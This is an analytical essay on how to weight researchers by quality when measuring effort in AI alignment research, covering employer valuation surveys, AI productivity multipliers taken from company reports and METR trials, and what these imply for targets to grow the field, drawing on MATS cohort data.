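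The 0.30 comes from Kyvik's 1989 figures for Norwegian universities, where the less prolific half of the tenured staff produced about 15 per cent of the output, so their average output was 0.30 of the mean. The calculator applies this to juniors on the grounds that they cluster in the lower half.

The average is correct for the lower half of tenured staff, but this group is a poor substitute for juniors. Its members are established academics who publish little, perhaps because they mostly teach or have lost interest in research, which is very different from a recent graduate working full time on alignment. Some juniors also belong in the upper half, where the average is 1.70. If one in five does and the rest match the lower half's average, the mean for juniors is 0.58, nearly twice the calculator's figure. Counting papers may also undervalue beginners, since Yu and colleagues found that papers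 with early-career first authors receive more citations.

Juniors probably do produce less than average, so 0.30 is better seen as a low estimate than as a mistake. Using 0.58 for the first two years raises the newcomer's total from 1.7 to 2.3 quality-adjusted years. This change matters less than the assumed benefit of a doubling, which could easily be twice or half as large.

*The different responses of universities to introduction of performance-based research funding* (2021) rates Italian professors by "fractional scientific strength", a proxy for the value of their publications per euro spent on research. This makes it fairer to compare professors with different resources. But a professor who costs and produces twice as much as another gets the same score, despite contributing twice as much to the field. Multiplying the score by the cost fixes this, but the result is just the value of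 the publications.

Publication records do badly on all four hard cases. A researcher who spends five years on a dead end gets a lot of credit if the approach was fashionable and produced many papers, but none if they published only at the end or not at all. The engineer and the mentor get almost no credit. Harmful work can get a lot of credit because people who build AI systems cite whatever helps them.

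A commenter on the calculator thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to commercialise. The calculator's creator suggested allowing a 10 per cent chance that research makes AI more dangerous. If each doubling of effort either lowers or raises the risk by 10 per cent, the expected reduction falls from 10 to 8 per cent. But this correction applies to the whole field, so it doesn't lower a harmful researcher's weight relative to anyone else's.

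### What employers and researchers would pay

Employers can see contributions that never appear in a publication record. Several surveys have asked them what a hire is worth, but most respondents worked at organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Alignment groups were only a small part of the sample.

In 2017, leaders estimated how much in donations they would need to make up for a recent hire disappearing and doing no valuable work for three years. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* reports medians of $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. The averages were $1.2 million and $7.6 million, but removing one outlier cut the senior average to $3.6 million. The next survey, 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional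 effective altruism* (2018), had similar results. Its 37 respondents included one each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, DeepMind and OpenAI.

80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* later advised against relying on the exact numbers, because most respondents seemed to have thought for only a couple of minutes. An organisation that raises money easily may also ask for a huge sum to give up a hire because it has little use for more, and losing a hire means paying for another search.

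In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 people at a meeting of leaders in effective altruism and separated several meanings of "value":

| Average valuation | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| First-choice candidate instead of the second choice | $89,000 | $455,000 |
| Filling the post instead of leaving it empty | $272,000 | $1,450,000 |
| A similar person joining the movement | $2,038,000 | $7,308,000 |

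Individual answers to the same question typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The ratios are more useful than the dollar amounts, because easy fundraising inflates an organisation's answers about both junior and senior staff. The median respondent valued a senior hire at four to five times a junior one. On average, the second-choice candidate was worth about 70 per cent as much as the first.

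These answers are probably net of the cost of employing someone, which exaggerates differences in output. In an example from 80,000 Hours, three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time, so their net values are $50,000, $10,000 and zero. Anyone using employer valuations as productivity weights therefore has to add the costs back first.

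*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* measured value in researchers instead of dollars. Fifty people with experience of alignment valued other things relative to one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. The median respondent considered one such graduate as valuable as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker, and an academic researcher as valuable as about five such graduates. A commenter had trouble valuing an "exceptional" researcher, because such people could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more. The same commenter, who knew the MATS programme well, said that its mentors rarely compete for the same applicants. If so, a researcher's productivity depends partly on who supervises them, and a single weight can only average over the places where they might work.

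Employer valuations are the best of these methods for the engineer, and for a mentor whose students stay in the organisation. If the students leave, only the question about the wider movement covers their later work. Employers value the researcher pursuing a dead end as long as they believe in the approach. Their valuations are least reliable for harmful work, since an AI company may value the harmful researcher for the results that do the damage.

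Researchers can also reveal how productive they think they are. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, infer this from how much salary researchers would give up for more resources. In the simplest version, an extra unit of input lets someone produce α units of knowledge, each worth p to them. They should be willing to pay up to pα for that input, so

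α = willingness to pay / p.

Their full model also accounts for researchers' time, funding and preferences. They applied it to hypothetical choices by professors at about 150 American institutions. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of research funding. Within broad fields, the professor at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th. Within narrower fields and with more controls, the ratio was about 29. For comparison, the same ratio is 13 in a lognormal distribution with σ = 1.

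Bertolotti and colleagues regard their figures as plausible upper bounds and can't separate ability from accumulated advantage. They attribute about half the variance in output to productivity, which is consistent with a personal share of between a quarter and two thirds. Their method requires researchers to judge themselves accurately, though it needs no record of output. It gives too much weight to researchers who are overconfident or who do harmful work they believe is useful.

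### When the weights come from the results

Weighting researchers by their results is circular. Suppose a modeller sets each researcher's weight to their results divided by those of a reference researcher. The weights then add up to the field's total results divided by a constant, so "effort" is proportional to results and can't explain them.

If 100 people in a field produce 200 results in one decade and 200 people produce 200 results in the next, output per researcher has halved. If researchers are weighted by their results, measured effort is the same in both decades, and so is output per unit of effort. A modeller would conclude that the researchers had become weaker and that the problem had not become harder. The data can't support that conclusion, because the weights would be the same if the researchers were just as good and the problem had become twice as hard.

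Giving dead ends a weight of zero causes a related error. In the illustrative box, after 1,000 researcher-years without success, the next researcher-year has a chance of success of about 1 in 6,900. If 900 of those years went into dead ends and get zero weight, the stock appears to be only 100 researcher-years and the chance appears to be 1 in 920, so the modeller would overestimate the value of another researcher more than sevenfold.

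The methods are circular to different degrees. Bonuses often reward recent results, and experts may already know which topics succeeded. Employers who value a recent hire have already seen some of that person's work. 80,000 Hours drafted an alternative question that would reduce this problem. It asks leaders to imagine a new applicant who is as far ahead of the runner-up as their last hire appeared to be at the time of the hiring decision.

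A researcher's earlier results can still provide a weight for later work. Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's Q changes little between the two halves of a career, so a modeller could estimate it from the first half and apply it to the second. This method is circular only if the modeller also uses the weights to explain the first half.

### What a usable weight has to satisfy

A modeller should set a researcher's weight before knowing the results of their work. Evidence from a finished project can change the weight for future years, but not for the years already spent. A brilliant researcher who spends five years on a dead end should therefore keep a high weight for all five, because the field used that much talent to learn that the approach fails.

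Weights also have to be comparable across years, but every common reference point changes over time. The average graduate's wage depends on who goes to college, and the average machine learning researcher changes as that field grows. Using the alignment field's current average is worse, because the weights then average 1 every year and quality-weighted effort always equals headcount, even if newcomers are far better or worse than their predecessors. A fixed reference, such as the median alignment researcher of 2023, avoids this. Judges could also score some old profiles alongside the new ones each year, without knowing which are which, to check that their standards have not changed.

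A researcher's weight should include effects on other people, but those effects should be counted only once, as with a star and the star's co-authors. The engineer can have a weight of 2 if the modeller gives each of the ten colleagues a weight of 1. Giving the colleagues their faster rate of 1.2 as well would count the engineer's effect twice. A mentor's weight can cause the same double counting, because the students' later work will be included in their own weights.

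Harm is better counted separately than subtracted from effort. Suppose a field has done 100 units of useful work, and other projects have done damage worth 90. The field's stock of effort is still 100, because that much work has already gone into the easier problems, and the next useful unit will have a small effect. Subtracting the harm would reduce the stock to 10 and make the next unit look ten times as valuable.

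None of the existing methods meets all these conditions. The closest practical approach is probably to ask several people who know the field to place each new researcher in one of four or five broad classes, based on that person's likely effect on the whole field. The judges shouldn't be the researcher's employers, and later judgements would apply only to later years. The fixed reference would also have to specify the researcher's tools, because a median researcher who directs AI agents may produce far more than the same person without them.

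## How AI assistance changes the weights

Ten people who direct AI agents can do more research in a year than ten people without them, so a count of people no longer measures how much research goes into a problem. Quality weights don't fix this on their own, because output now depends on the tools as well as the person.

The simplest correction gives each researcher two numbers. One is q, the researcher's productivity without AI, relative to the reference researcher. The other is m, the factor by which AI multiplies it. A field's effort for the year is the sum over everyone in it:

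effort = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … + qₙmₙ

The factor m was close to 1 for most researchers until a few years ago and has risen since, so a researcher-year from 2026 adds more to the stock than one from 2020. If m were the same for everyone in every year, it would cancel out of the logarithmic formula, as any constant factor does.

### Why an average multiplier is not enough

Of the ten invented researchers introduced earlier, one has a productivity of 10 and the other nine have 1 each.

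| Whose output AI doubles | Effort | Average m per person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 19 | 1.0 |
| Only the top researcher's | 29 | 1.1 |
| Only the other nine's | 28 | 1.9 |
| Everyone's | 38 | 2.0 |

Effort rises by about half whether AI helps only the top researcher or only the other nine, although the average multiplier is 1.1 in one case and 1.9 in the other. A modeller who knows only the average multiplier therefore can't work out the effort. The exact relation is

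effort per person = (mean of q × mean of m) + covariance of q and m.

The covariance is positive if more productive people gain more from AI, and negative if they gain less.

AI assistance also affects how unequal researchers are. Suppose productivity without AI, q, is lognormal with σ = 1, so that the top tenth of researchers produce 39 per cent of the output. If a researcher with four times another's productivity gets twice the multiplier from AI, the top tenth's share rises to 59 per cent. If that researcher gets half the multiplier, the share falls to 22 per cent.

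### Whether better researchers gain more

AI could narrow differences in productivity by helping people with whatever they do worst. If AI made everyone equally good at four of Shockley's eight hurdles, σ would fall from 1 to 0.7, and the top tenth of researchers' share of output would fall from 39 to 28 per cent. But AI could also widen them, because someone who knows which experiments are worth running can now direct many agents. Epoch AI expects people with deep research intuition and long experience of managing research to gain more and more.

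*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of narrowing. The researchers searched the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints, posted up to June 2024, for statistical signs of AI-written text. They then compared authors' output before and after their first abstract with such signs with that of similar authors who had none. Adoption was associated with a rise in output of 36 per cent in a repository that mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, 53 per cent in biology and 60 per cent in the social sciences.

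The rise was 43 to 89 per cent for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24 to 46 per cent for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. One would expect this if AI mainly made writing in English easier. But fluency in English is not the same as research ability, and the comparison doesn't sort authors by their earlier output. Kusumegi and colleagues also don't claim that AI caused the rise. Authors who are already having a productive year submit more abstracts, which gives the detector more chances to classify them as adopters.

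*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger gap, based on 41.3 million natural science papers since 1980. Scientists who used AI methods published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Most of these methods were older kinds of machine learning, not language models.

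The figure compares different people, so setting m to 3 on this evidence would be a mistake. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but those who adopted AI may still have had more money or more students later. The study's figures on team size suggest a smaller effect. Papers that used AI had 5.6 authors on average and other papers had 6.9, so if both kinds took the same time and were equally valuable, AI raised output per person by 24 per cent. Teams that used AI had 31 per cent fewer junior scientists and 11 per cent fewer established ones. A headcount would show the smaller teams as a loss of effort.

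The most direct evidence on skill comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. An AI classifier rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. The agent typically took five actions in response to a novice's prompt and twelve in response to an expert's. Novices had a verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or above.

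Most of the gain therefore comes from basic competence, and mastery adds little. But a success rate isn't a productivity multiplier, because a novice who succeeds at something they could never have done alone gains much more than an expert who would have succeeded anyway and only saves time. The ratings also apply to one task at a time, so an excellent theorist can be rated a novice at running large experiments.

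Use of AI is very unequal even inside one company. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median user on its research staff consumed just over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August, while the user at the 90th percentile consumed over $7,000, about 12 times as much. In a lognormal distribution with σ = 1, the 90th percentile is 3.6 times the median. If the heaviest users are also the best researchers, AI is making effort more unequal, but OpenAI doesn't report whether they are.

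None of these studies measures how m varies with a researcher's earlier productivity. Until one does, the most defensible default is to assign the same m to everyone with the same tools, and to check how much the result changes if m rises or falls with q.

### What companies' figures convert into

AI companies now publish several measures of how much of their research AI does. In September, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In September, it estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

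The table shows the multipliers that someone might naively take from these figures.

| Measure | Naive conversion | m |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | add them to the human day | 4.1 |
| $2,400 of AI a day | divide by a skilled wage of $400 a day, add the person | 7 |
| 8 times as much code | treat code as research | 8 |
| Claude leads 26% of the work | assume this work takes no human time: 1/(1 − 0.26) | 1.35 |

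Agent time is a poor substitute for researcher-years because eight hours of an agent's work may achieve as much as a week of human work, or nothing. According to OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

Task completion is closer to what a modeller needs. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the rate ranged from 79 per cent for checking training runs to 25 per cent for complex code that runs finished models.

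Suppose a researcher delegates two three-hour tasks a day and spends half an hour per task describing it and checking the result. At a success rate of 46 per cent, this saves about 1.8 hours of an eight-hour day, which makes m about 1.3. The calculation needs the number of tasks and the checking time as well as the success rate. If researchers delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate can stay flat while m rises.

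Spending on coding agents is rising too fast to be a measure of output. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds this recent growth rate by valuing usage at list prices. The median researcher's use quadrupled between mid-August and the November report, and it's hard to believe that their output did too. Spending is still worth recording, because it shows that part of m depends on the employer's budget. At $2,400 a day, a year's use costs about $600,000. A researcher who leaves for a non-profit that can't pay this keeps q but loses much of m.

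For code, Kwa (2026) works out a conversion in a note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Assume that a researcher's output is

output = code^β × other work^(1−β),

where β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. If β is a half and only code increases, eight times as much code multiplies research output by √8, or 2.8. The result barely depends on how well code can replace other work. If it's a poor replacement, researchers must have become about 23 times as fast at coding and moved most of their time to other things. If it's a good one, they must now code nearly all day and be only about four times as fast. The multiplier is between 2.7 and 3.1 in both cases.

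Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. It would fall to around 2 if AI also writes nearly twice as many lines for the same job. Both figures depend on Kwa's own modelling choices, which others at METR disagree with. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but some may write extra code because it has become fun.

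Anthropic's 26 per cent could be too high or too low as a guide to m. Its own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work that Claude led, so that work still took human time. Some of it may also never have been done without Claude. But Claude probably speeds up part of the other 74 per cent, and the figure leaves out that speedup.

The overall pace of research is a separate quantity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

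Progress depends on computing power as well as labour, so labour has to more than double for the pace to double. Kwa treats the pace as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. On that basis, AI's share of the acceleration implies an m of about 2.9, with a range of 1.15 to 5.4 if the 80 per cent applies throughout. That range is far too wide to give a precise number of researcher-years.

### Measuring the multiplier directly

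The obvious way to measure m is to give people AI for some tasks and not for others. METR did this with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025 and found that AI made them about 20 per cent slower, so m was below 1. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two selection problems in a repeat with newer tools. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and one participant told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Both problems remove the cases where m is highest.

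Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's judgement. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. One question, which closely matches the definition of m, asked how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would need to replace them. Median answers to this and two similar questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2, while the median for speed was 3. Speed overstates m when people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before, such as an elaborate dashboard for a minor dataset.

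Even the answers about value may be too high. In the 2025 trial, participants overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Seven people in the survey gave at least two answers of 10 or more. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a better design, in which nobody had to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

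The trial gives only the ratio between the two models' values of m, not the values themselves. That is enough to compare years in a logarithmic model. If a later trial compared Fable 5 with its successor, a modeller could multiply the two ratios, much as statisticians link price indices from one year to the next. But this pilot used a single task with an easily measured result, and results in much of alignment research are harder to measure.

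### Research taste in forecasting models

AI seems to help less with choosing research directions than with carrying them out. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have done better with smaller decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal comparison of the next steps chosen by Claude and by researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice held up against the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and 64 per cent by April 2026.

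For this reason some forecasters model research taste separately from the labour of running experiments. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will automate coding and then research. In it,

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput.

Throughput depends on computing power and coding labour. Extra labour has diminishing returns, so doubling it has the same effect as only about 1.4 times as much labour working in sequence. Human taste is lognormally distributed, with the median researcher at 1 and the 99.9th percentile at 3.7. This implies a σ of about 0.42, slightly below the range suggested earlier for the personal part of inequality in output. The two figures are compatible because taste is only one part of ability.

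The gap of 3.7 is an assumption. A survey gives some support to the lognormal shape, but it covered only 12 people. The model also extends the curve far beyond any human. An AI system nine standard deviations above the median would have about 45 times the median taste, and nobody knows whether ideas that much better exist.

In the model, copying a top researcher raises research effort far more than adding average ones. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, and its throughput depends equally on computing power and labour. Adding AI systems equivalent to 100 average researchers leaves taste unchanged and raises research effort by about 19 per cent. If the 100 systems instead have the taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, they can take over choosing experiments from people with worse taste, and research effort roughly quadruples.

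Copying an AI system also avoids the fall in average quality that occurs when the best researchers join a field first, because the thousandth copy is as good as the first. But the copies may all have the same ideas, in which case a thousand of them choose experiments no better than one does. Adding up their research taste would then be a mistake, which the AI Futures Model avoids by averaging taste instead. However, an average probably undervalues the few people who set the direction for everyone else, and the model's developers considered a different rule for that reason.

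The gain from copying also depends on how much better the best researchers really are. Epoch AI points out that simulating a top researcher would help far less if large pay gaps come mainly from the superstar effect.

### When papers become cheap

AI also makes publication records, which many estimates of q rely on, less reliable. If half the biologists in a field adopt AI and write 53 per cent more papers, as Kusumegi and colleagues' estimate suggests, the field's output of papers rises by 26 per cent. Some of that increase may be additional research, but some may be the same research split into more papers, or drafts that nobody would have finished before. Paper counts don't distinguish between these, and they rank people who use AI for writing above equally good colleagues who don't.

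Polished writing no longer helps a reader tell strong papers from weak ones. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI text, but with a lower chance among papers with such signs. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

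Weighting papers by citations doesn't solve the problem. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), which draws on records of 227 million works, found that papers based on AI methods receive more citations than others but are also more likely to be retracted and concentrate on fewer topics. Hao and colleagues found a similar narrowing, of 4.6 per cent, and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists who follow up the same work. If AI draws researchers towards the same data-rich problems, their contributions overlap, and the sum of q times m overstates what the field gains.

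For researchers with long enough careers, a modeller can estimate q from papers written before 2023, because few people used language models then, and take m from trials or surveys. Newcomers have no such record, so judges would have to assess them on work done with known tools and compare them only with people who had the same tools.

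## What quality weighting does to growth targets for the alignment field

People who think time to solve alignment is short often want the field to grow faster, and they usually state their target as a number of people. Whether such a target is worth pursuing depends on what the additional people would contribute and whether the field could gain as much effort another way.

### Counting the field

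*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) counted 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations working on technical AI safety. It counted another 500 FTEs at 49 organisations working on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. An exponential curve fitted to the years since 2010 shows technical FTEs growing by 21 per cent a year.

McAleese guessed how many people worked on safety at each organisation from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. For earlier years, the model assumes that every organisation has had its present safety staff since its founding, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety FTEs in 2010, the year it started. The model shows about 50 researchers in the whole field in 2015, but a reader remembered at most 30. Inflated early figures make growth look slower than it was. McAleese's 2022 count of 300 technical FTEs implies growth of 26 per cent a year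 since then, but that is probably too high, because the newer count includes organisations that the older one missed.

The count also covers only people at organisations known for AI safety. Several readers objected that many academics work on safety without using the label. One noticed that McAleese keeps revising past figures upwards, and inferred that the true number today could be 50 to 100 per cent higher. In the other direction, a member of a Cambridge research centre listed with 25 FTEs thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant.

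Evidence from 2026 supports the readers' objection. An AI classifier sorted every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences and found 744 safety papers in 2025 and 999 in 2026, although one of the three 2026 conferences had not yet taken place. Of the 954 papers from 2026 with available full text, only 150 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five of the nine in 2019. Most of the growth in published work therefore comes from people McAleese would miss, though some of the papers may have little to do with alignment. Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

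For a growth target, an undercount does no harm if it stays constant, because a constant factor doesn't change the number of doublings ahead.

### A target of 50 per cent a year

The forum post that compared alignment with steam engines and the Apollo programme puts the field's present growth rate at about 20 per cent. Its author hopes that AI with general human-level ability is at least five years away, wants alignment finished by then, and proposes raising the growth rate to 50 per cent. The author notes that some start-ups grow that fast for several years, though it causes headaches and some inefficiency.

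To see what this would achieve, take the present headcount as one unit. After long growth at 20 per cent a year, the stock of past work is 1/ln(1.2), or about 5.5 years of work at the present headcount. (This treats growth as continuous.) Over the next five years, growth at a rate g adds

added effort = ((1 + g)^5 − 1) / ln(1 + g).

If the field grows by 20 per cent a year for five years, it adds 8.2 units, which brings the total to 2.5 times the present stock. At 50 per cent a year it adds 16.3 units, and the total is 4.0 times the present stock. Starting from 600 people, the field would reach about 4,600 at the faster rate instead of 1,500. But most of the extra people arrive near the end of the five years, so the cumulative total is only 1.6 times the total at 20 per cent growth, or 0.67 of a doubling.

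The post's author guesses that alignment is about 10 per cent done, or 20 per cent excluding routine work that AI might do under supervision. After five years, those figures would be 25 and 50 per cent at the current growth rate, and 40 and 80 per cent at the higher rate.

A reader replied that a year of research achieves more now than it did in the nineteenth century. The reader added that a few top people have a disproportionate effect, so giving them more support should raise productivity a lot. The author agreed but answered that the 10 per cent guess rests mostly on the past five years of alignment research, which already had these advantages.

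That answer works for the comparison with steam engines but not for the growth target, because the projection assumes that thousands of newcomers will be as productive, on average, as the people who have done the work so far.

### The same target with the best people first

If instead the most able people joined first and productivity has a Pareto tail with α = 2, annual effort grows with the square root of headcount, as derived earlier. Headcount growth of 20 per cent a year then raises effort by 9.5 per cent a year, and growth of 50 per cent raises it by 22.5 per cent.

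Past effort also needs to be weighted by quality. If the early researchers were fewer but better, the field has already accumulated more effort than a simple headcount would give. The accumulated effort is 1/ln(1.095), or about 11 years of work at the present rate. The table shows the full illustrative calculation.

| | Proportional entry | Best-first entry, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock today, in years of present effort | 5.5 | 11.0 |
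| Added in five years, headcount growing 20% a year | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| Added in five years, headcount growing 50% a year | 16.3 | 8.7 |
| New total at 20%, relative to today | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| New total at 50%, relative to today | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Gain from faster growth, in doublings | 0.67 | 0.18 |

If the best researchers enter the field first, the same hiring campaign produces about a quarter as much growth. Discounting the new recruits without also reweighting past effort gives a gain of 0.26 of a doubling, which is still too high.

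If each doubling of effort cuts the risk by 10 per cent in relative terms, faster growth cuts it by 6.8 per cent under proportional entry and 1.9 per cent under best-first entry. The contrast is sharper if alignment is a fixed amount of work, as the post's author assumes. If 10 per cent of that work is done at the start, faster growth adds 15 percentage points to the share completed under proportional entry and only 2 under best-first entry.

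Neither column is the most likely case. With the headcount elasticity of 0.6 to 0.9 suggested earlier, faster growth is worth between 0.26 and 0.56 of a doubling. Uncertainty about past growth matters less. If the field had grown by 30 per cent a year until now, the proportional figure would be 0.75 instead of 0.67.

Time matters as much as quality, because the formula depends on the elasticity multiplied by the number of years. Five years at an elasticity of 0.6 give the same result as three years at an elasticity of 1. With two years left, even proportional entry adds only 0.12 of a doubling.

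At α = 2, reaching the fourfold total by hiring alone would require headcount to more than triple every year, to about 260,000 after five years, which is absurd. Under proportional entry, the original target stands. If newcomers were better than the people already in the field, it would be too pessimistic. The value of the target therefore depends heavily on who is applying.

### Applicants and places

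The best data on who is applying come from MATS, a mentoring programme for early-career researchers. Kidd, who helps run it, reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications to become a fellow are growing by 80 per cent a year and applications to become a mentor by 120 per cent. The number of researchers who end up working in the field grows by only 25 per cent a year. Kidd would like the field to be 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which requires growth of 33 to 78 per cent a year. At 25 per cent, it would be six times larger.

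If the pool of candidates is growing faster than the field, the field can hire more selectively. In the best-first formula with α = 2, effort is proportional to the square root of the product of pool size and headcount. If the pool grew 1.8-fold a year and headcount grew 1.25-fold, effort would grow by 50 per cent a year, since √(1.8 × 1.25) = 1.5. The field would then meet the post's target in quality-weighted terms without hiring any faster. This is optimistic because it assumes that the extra applicants are as able as the earlier ones and that selectors can identify the best.

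There is no shortage of trainees. MATS's summer 2026 programme was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors (*Summer 2026*), and MATS has since moved to three cohorts a year (MATS 2026). Three cohorts of that size would train 360 people a year. A field of 600 technical staff needs 300 more people to grow by 50 per cent in the first year. A 2026 review of hiring projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships of all kinds that year, about twice the number McAleese counted in the entire field.

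According to the growth proposal, funding limits expansion more than a lack of candidates or mentors does. But when MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, it found that technical organisations lack senior people to supervise juniors. Even organisations with money hesitate to hire, because a senior researcher can supervise only a few people well. Both accounts could be right, because plenty of researchers may be willing to mentor a fellow for twelve weeks, but a permanent employee needs supervision for years.

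The hiring review also reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Selectors who leave places empty despite hundreds of applicants must believe that quality falls quickly below their cutoff. Best-first entry predicts such a fall, but the selectors could be wrong about it.

### Whether applicants are getting better

In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said that the entry standard for MATS had risen with every programme for four years. The acceptance rate fell from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. Mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had improved.

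A commenter who knew the programme found this astonishing and thought the median participant had become a steadily worse contributor to the field, though perhaps better at machine learning. The commenter said that half the participants in a recent programme couldn't explain by the end why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd rejected the one-half figure and attributed the change to a shift from theoretical to experimental projects.

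In the same discussion, a participant in both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought that quality had fallen slightly, although in their view the fourth had more very incompetent people as well as more very impressive ones. Another commenter suggested that people with a long-standing interest in AI safety had applied to the first few programmes, leaving fewer of them for later ones. In that case, the most committed people would have entered first, which could happen even while technical ability rises.

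MATS later analysed its own records. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026) gives the mentors' ratings, out of 10, for four cohorts:

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Mean rating | Share rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7.0 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9.0 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

MATS describes these ratings as remarkably stable, but the last cohort's share of high ratings is nearly twice that of cohort 6.0, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. That is only one cohort, though, and mentors may adjust their standards to the fellows they are used to. The ratings are consistent with either a modest improvement or a modest decline in quality.

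The same records weaken one of Kidd's arguments. MATS (2026) found in three successive cohorts that coding test scores predicted who got in but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings. Rising test scores are therefore poor evidence that the research is getting better.

Stable average ratings in a growing programme would be good news for growth targets, because they are more consistent with proportional entry than with best-first entry, but the remark about the fourth cohort is a reason for caution. If selectors have become better at excluding weak candidates but also exclude unusual ones, the average could hold steady while the best candidates become less exceptional. A search that depends on a few outstanding people would then suffer without any change in the average rating.

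### What happens to the alumni

MATS says that 80 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2025 now work on AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent have co-founded organisations in the area. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* tracked more than 600 alumni of several fellowships on LinkedIn and found a similar proportion. It covers only people who listed the fellowship on their profile, and those who left the field may be less likely to do so. The alumni survey analysed by MATS (2026) has the same weakness, because its 123 respondents chose to take part and are probably more successful than the alumni who didn't.

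None of these figures measures how many people would have entered the field anyway. A programme that admits only the strongest candidates could have excellent alumni without making any difference to them. In a 2026 forum discussion, several readers asked fellowships to follow up applicants who only just missed a place, a method economists have used to study grants. Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get people into the field sooner, and that many of its results take 6 to 18 months to appear. One reader pointed out that the same comparison would also show whether a fellowship got people into their first jobs sooner.

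Someone who runs a smaller training programme raised a better objection, that comparing candidates near the cutoff would miss most of the programme's impact. The fifteenth and sixteenth candidates are much alike, but the programme exists mainly for its best three participants, who may achieve more than the other twelve combined. Staff at MATS likewise found it plausible that one to five scholars account for most of a cohort's impact, but had not yet checked.

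### Four ways to add effort

Supporters of broad recruitment see it as a search for rare people. Kidd argues that most clever people are outside the field, so reaching more of them should produce new ideas even if average quality falls. Programmes and grantmakers can keep their standards high at later stages.

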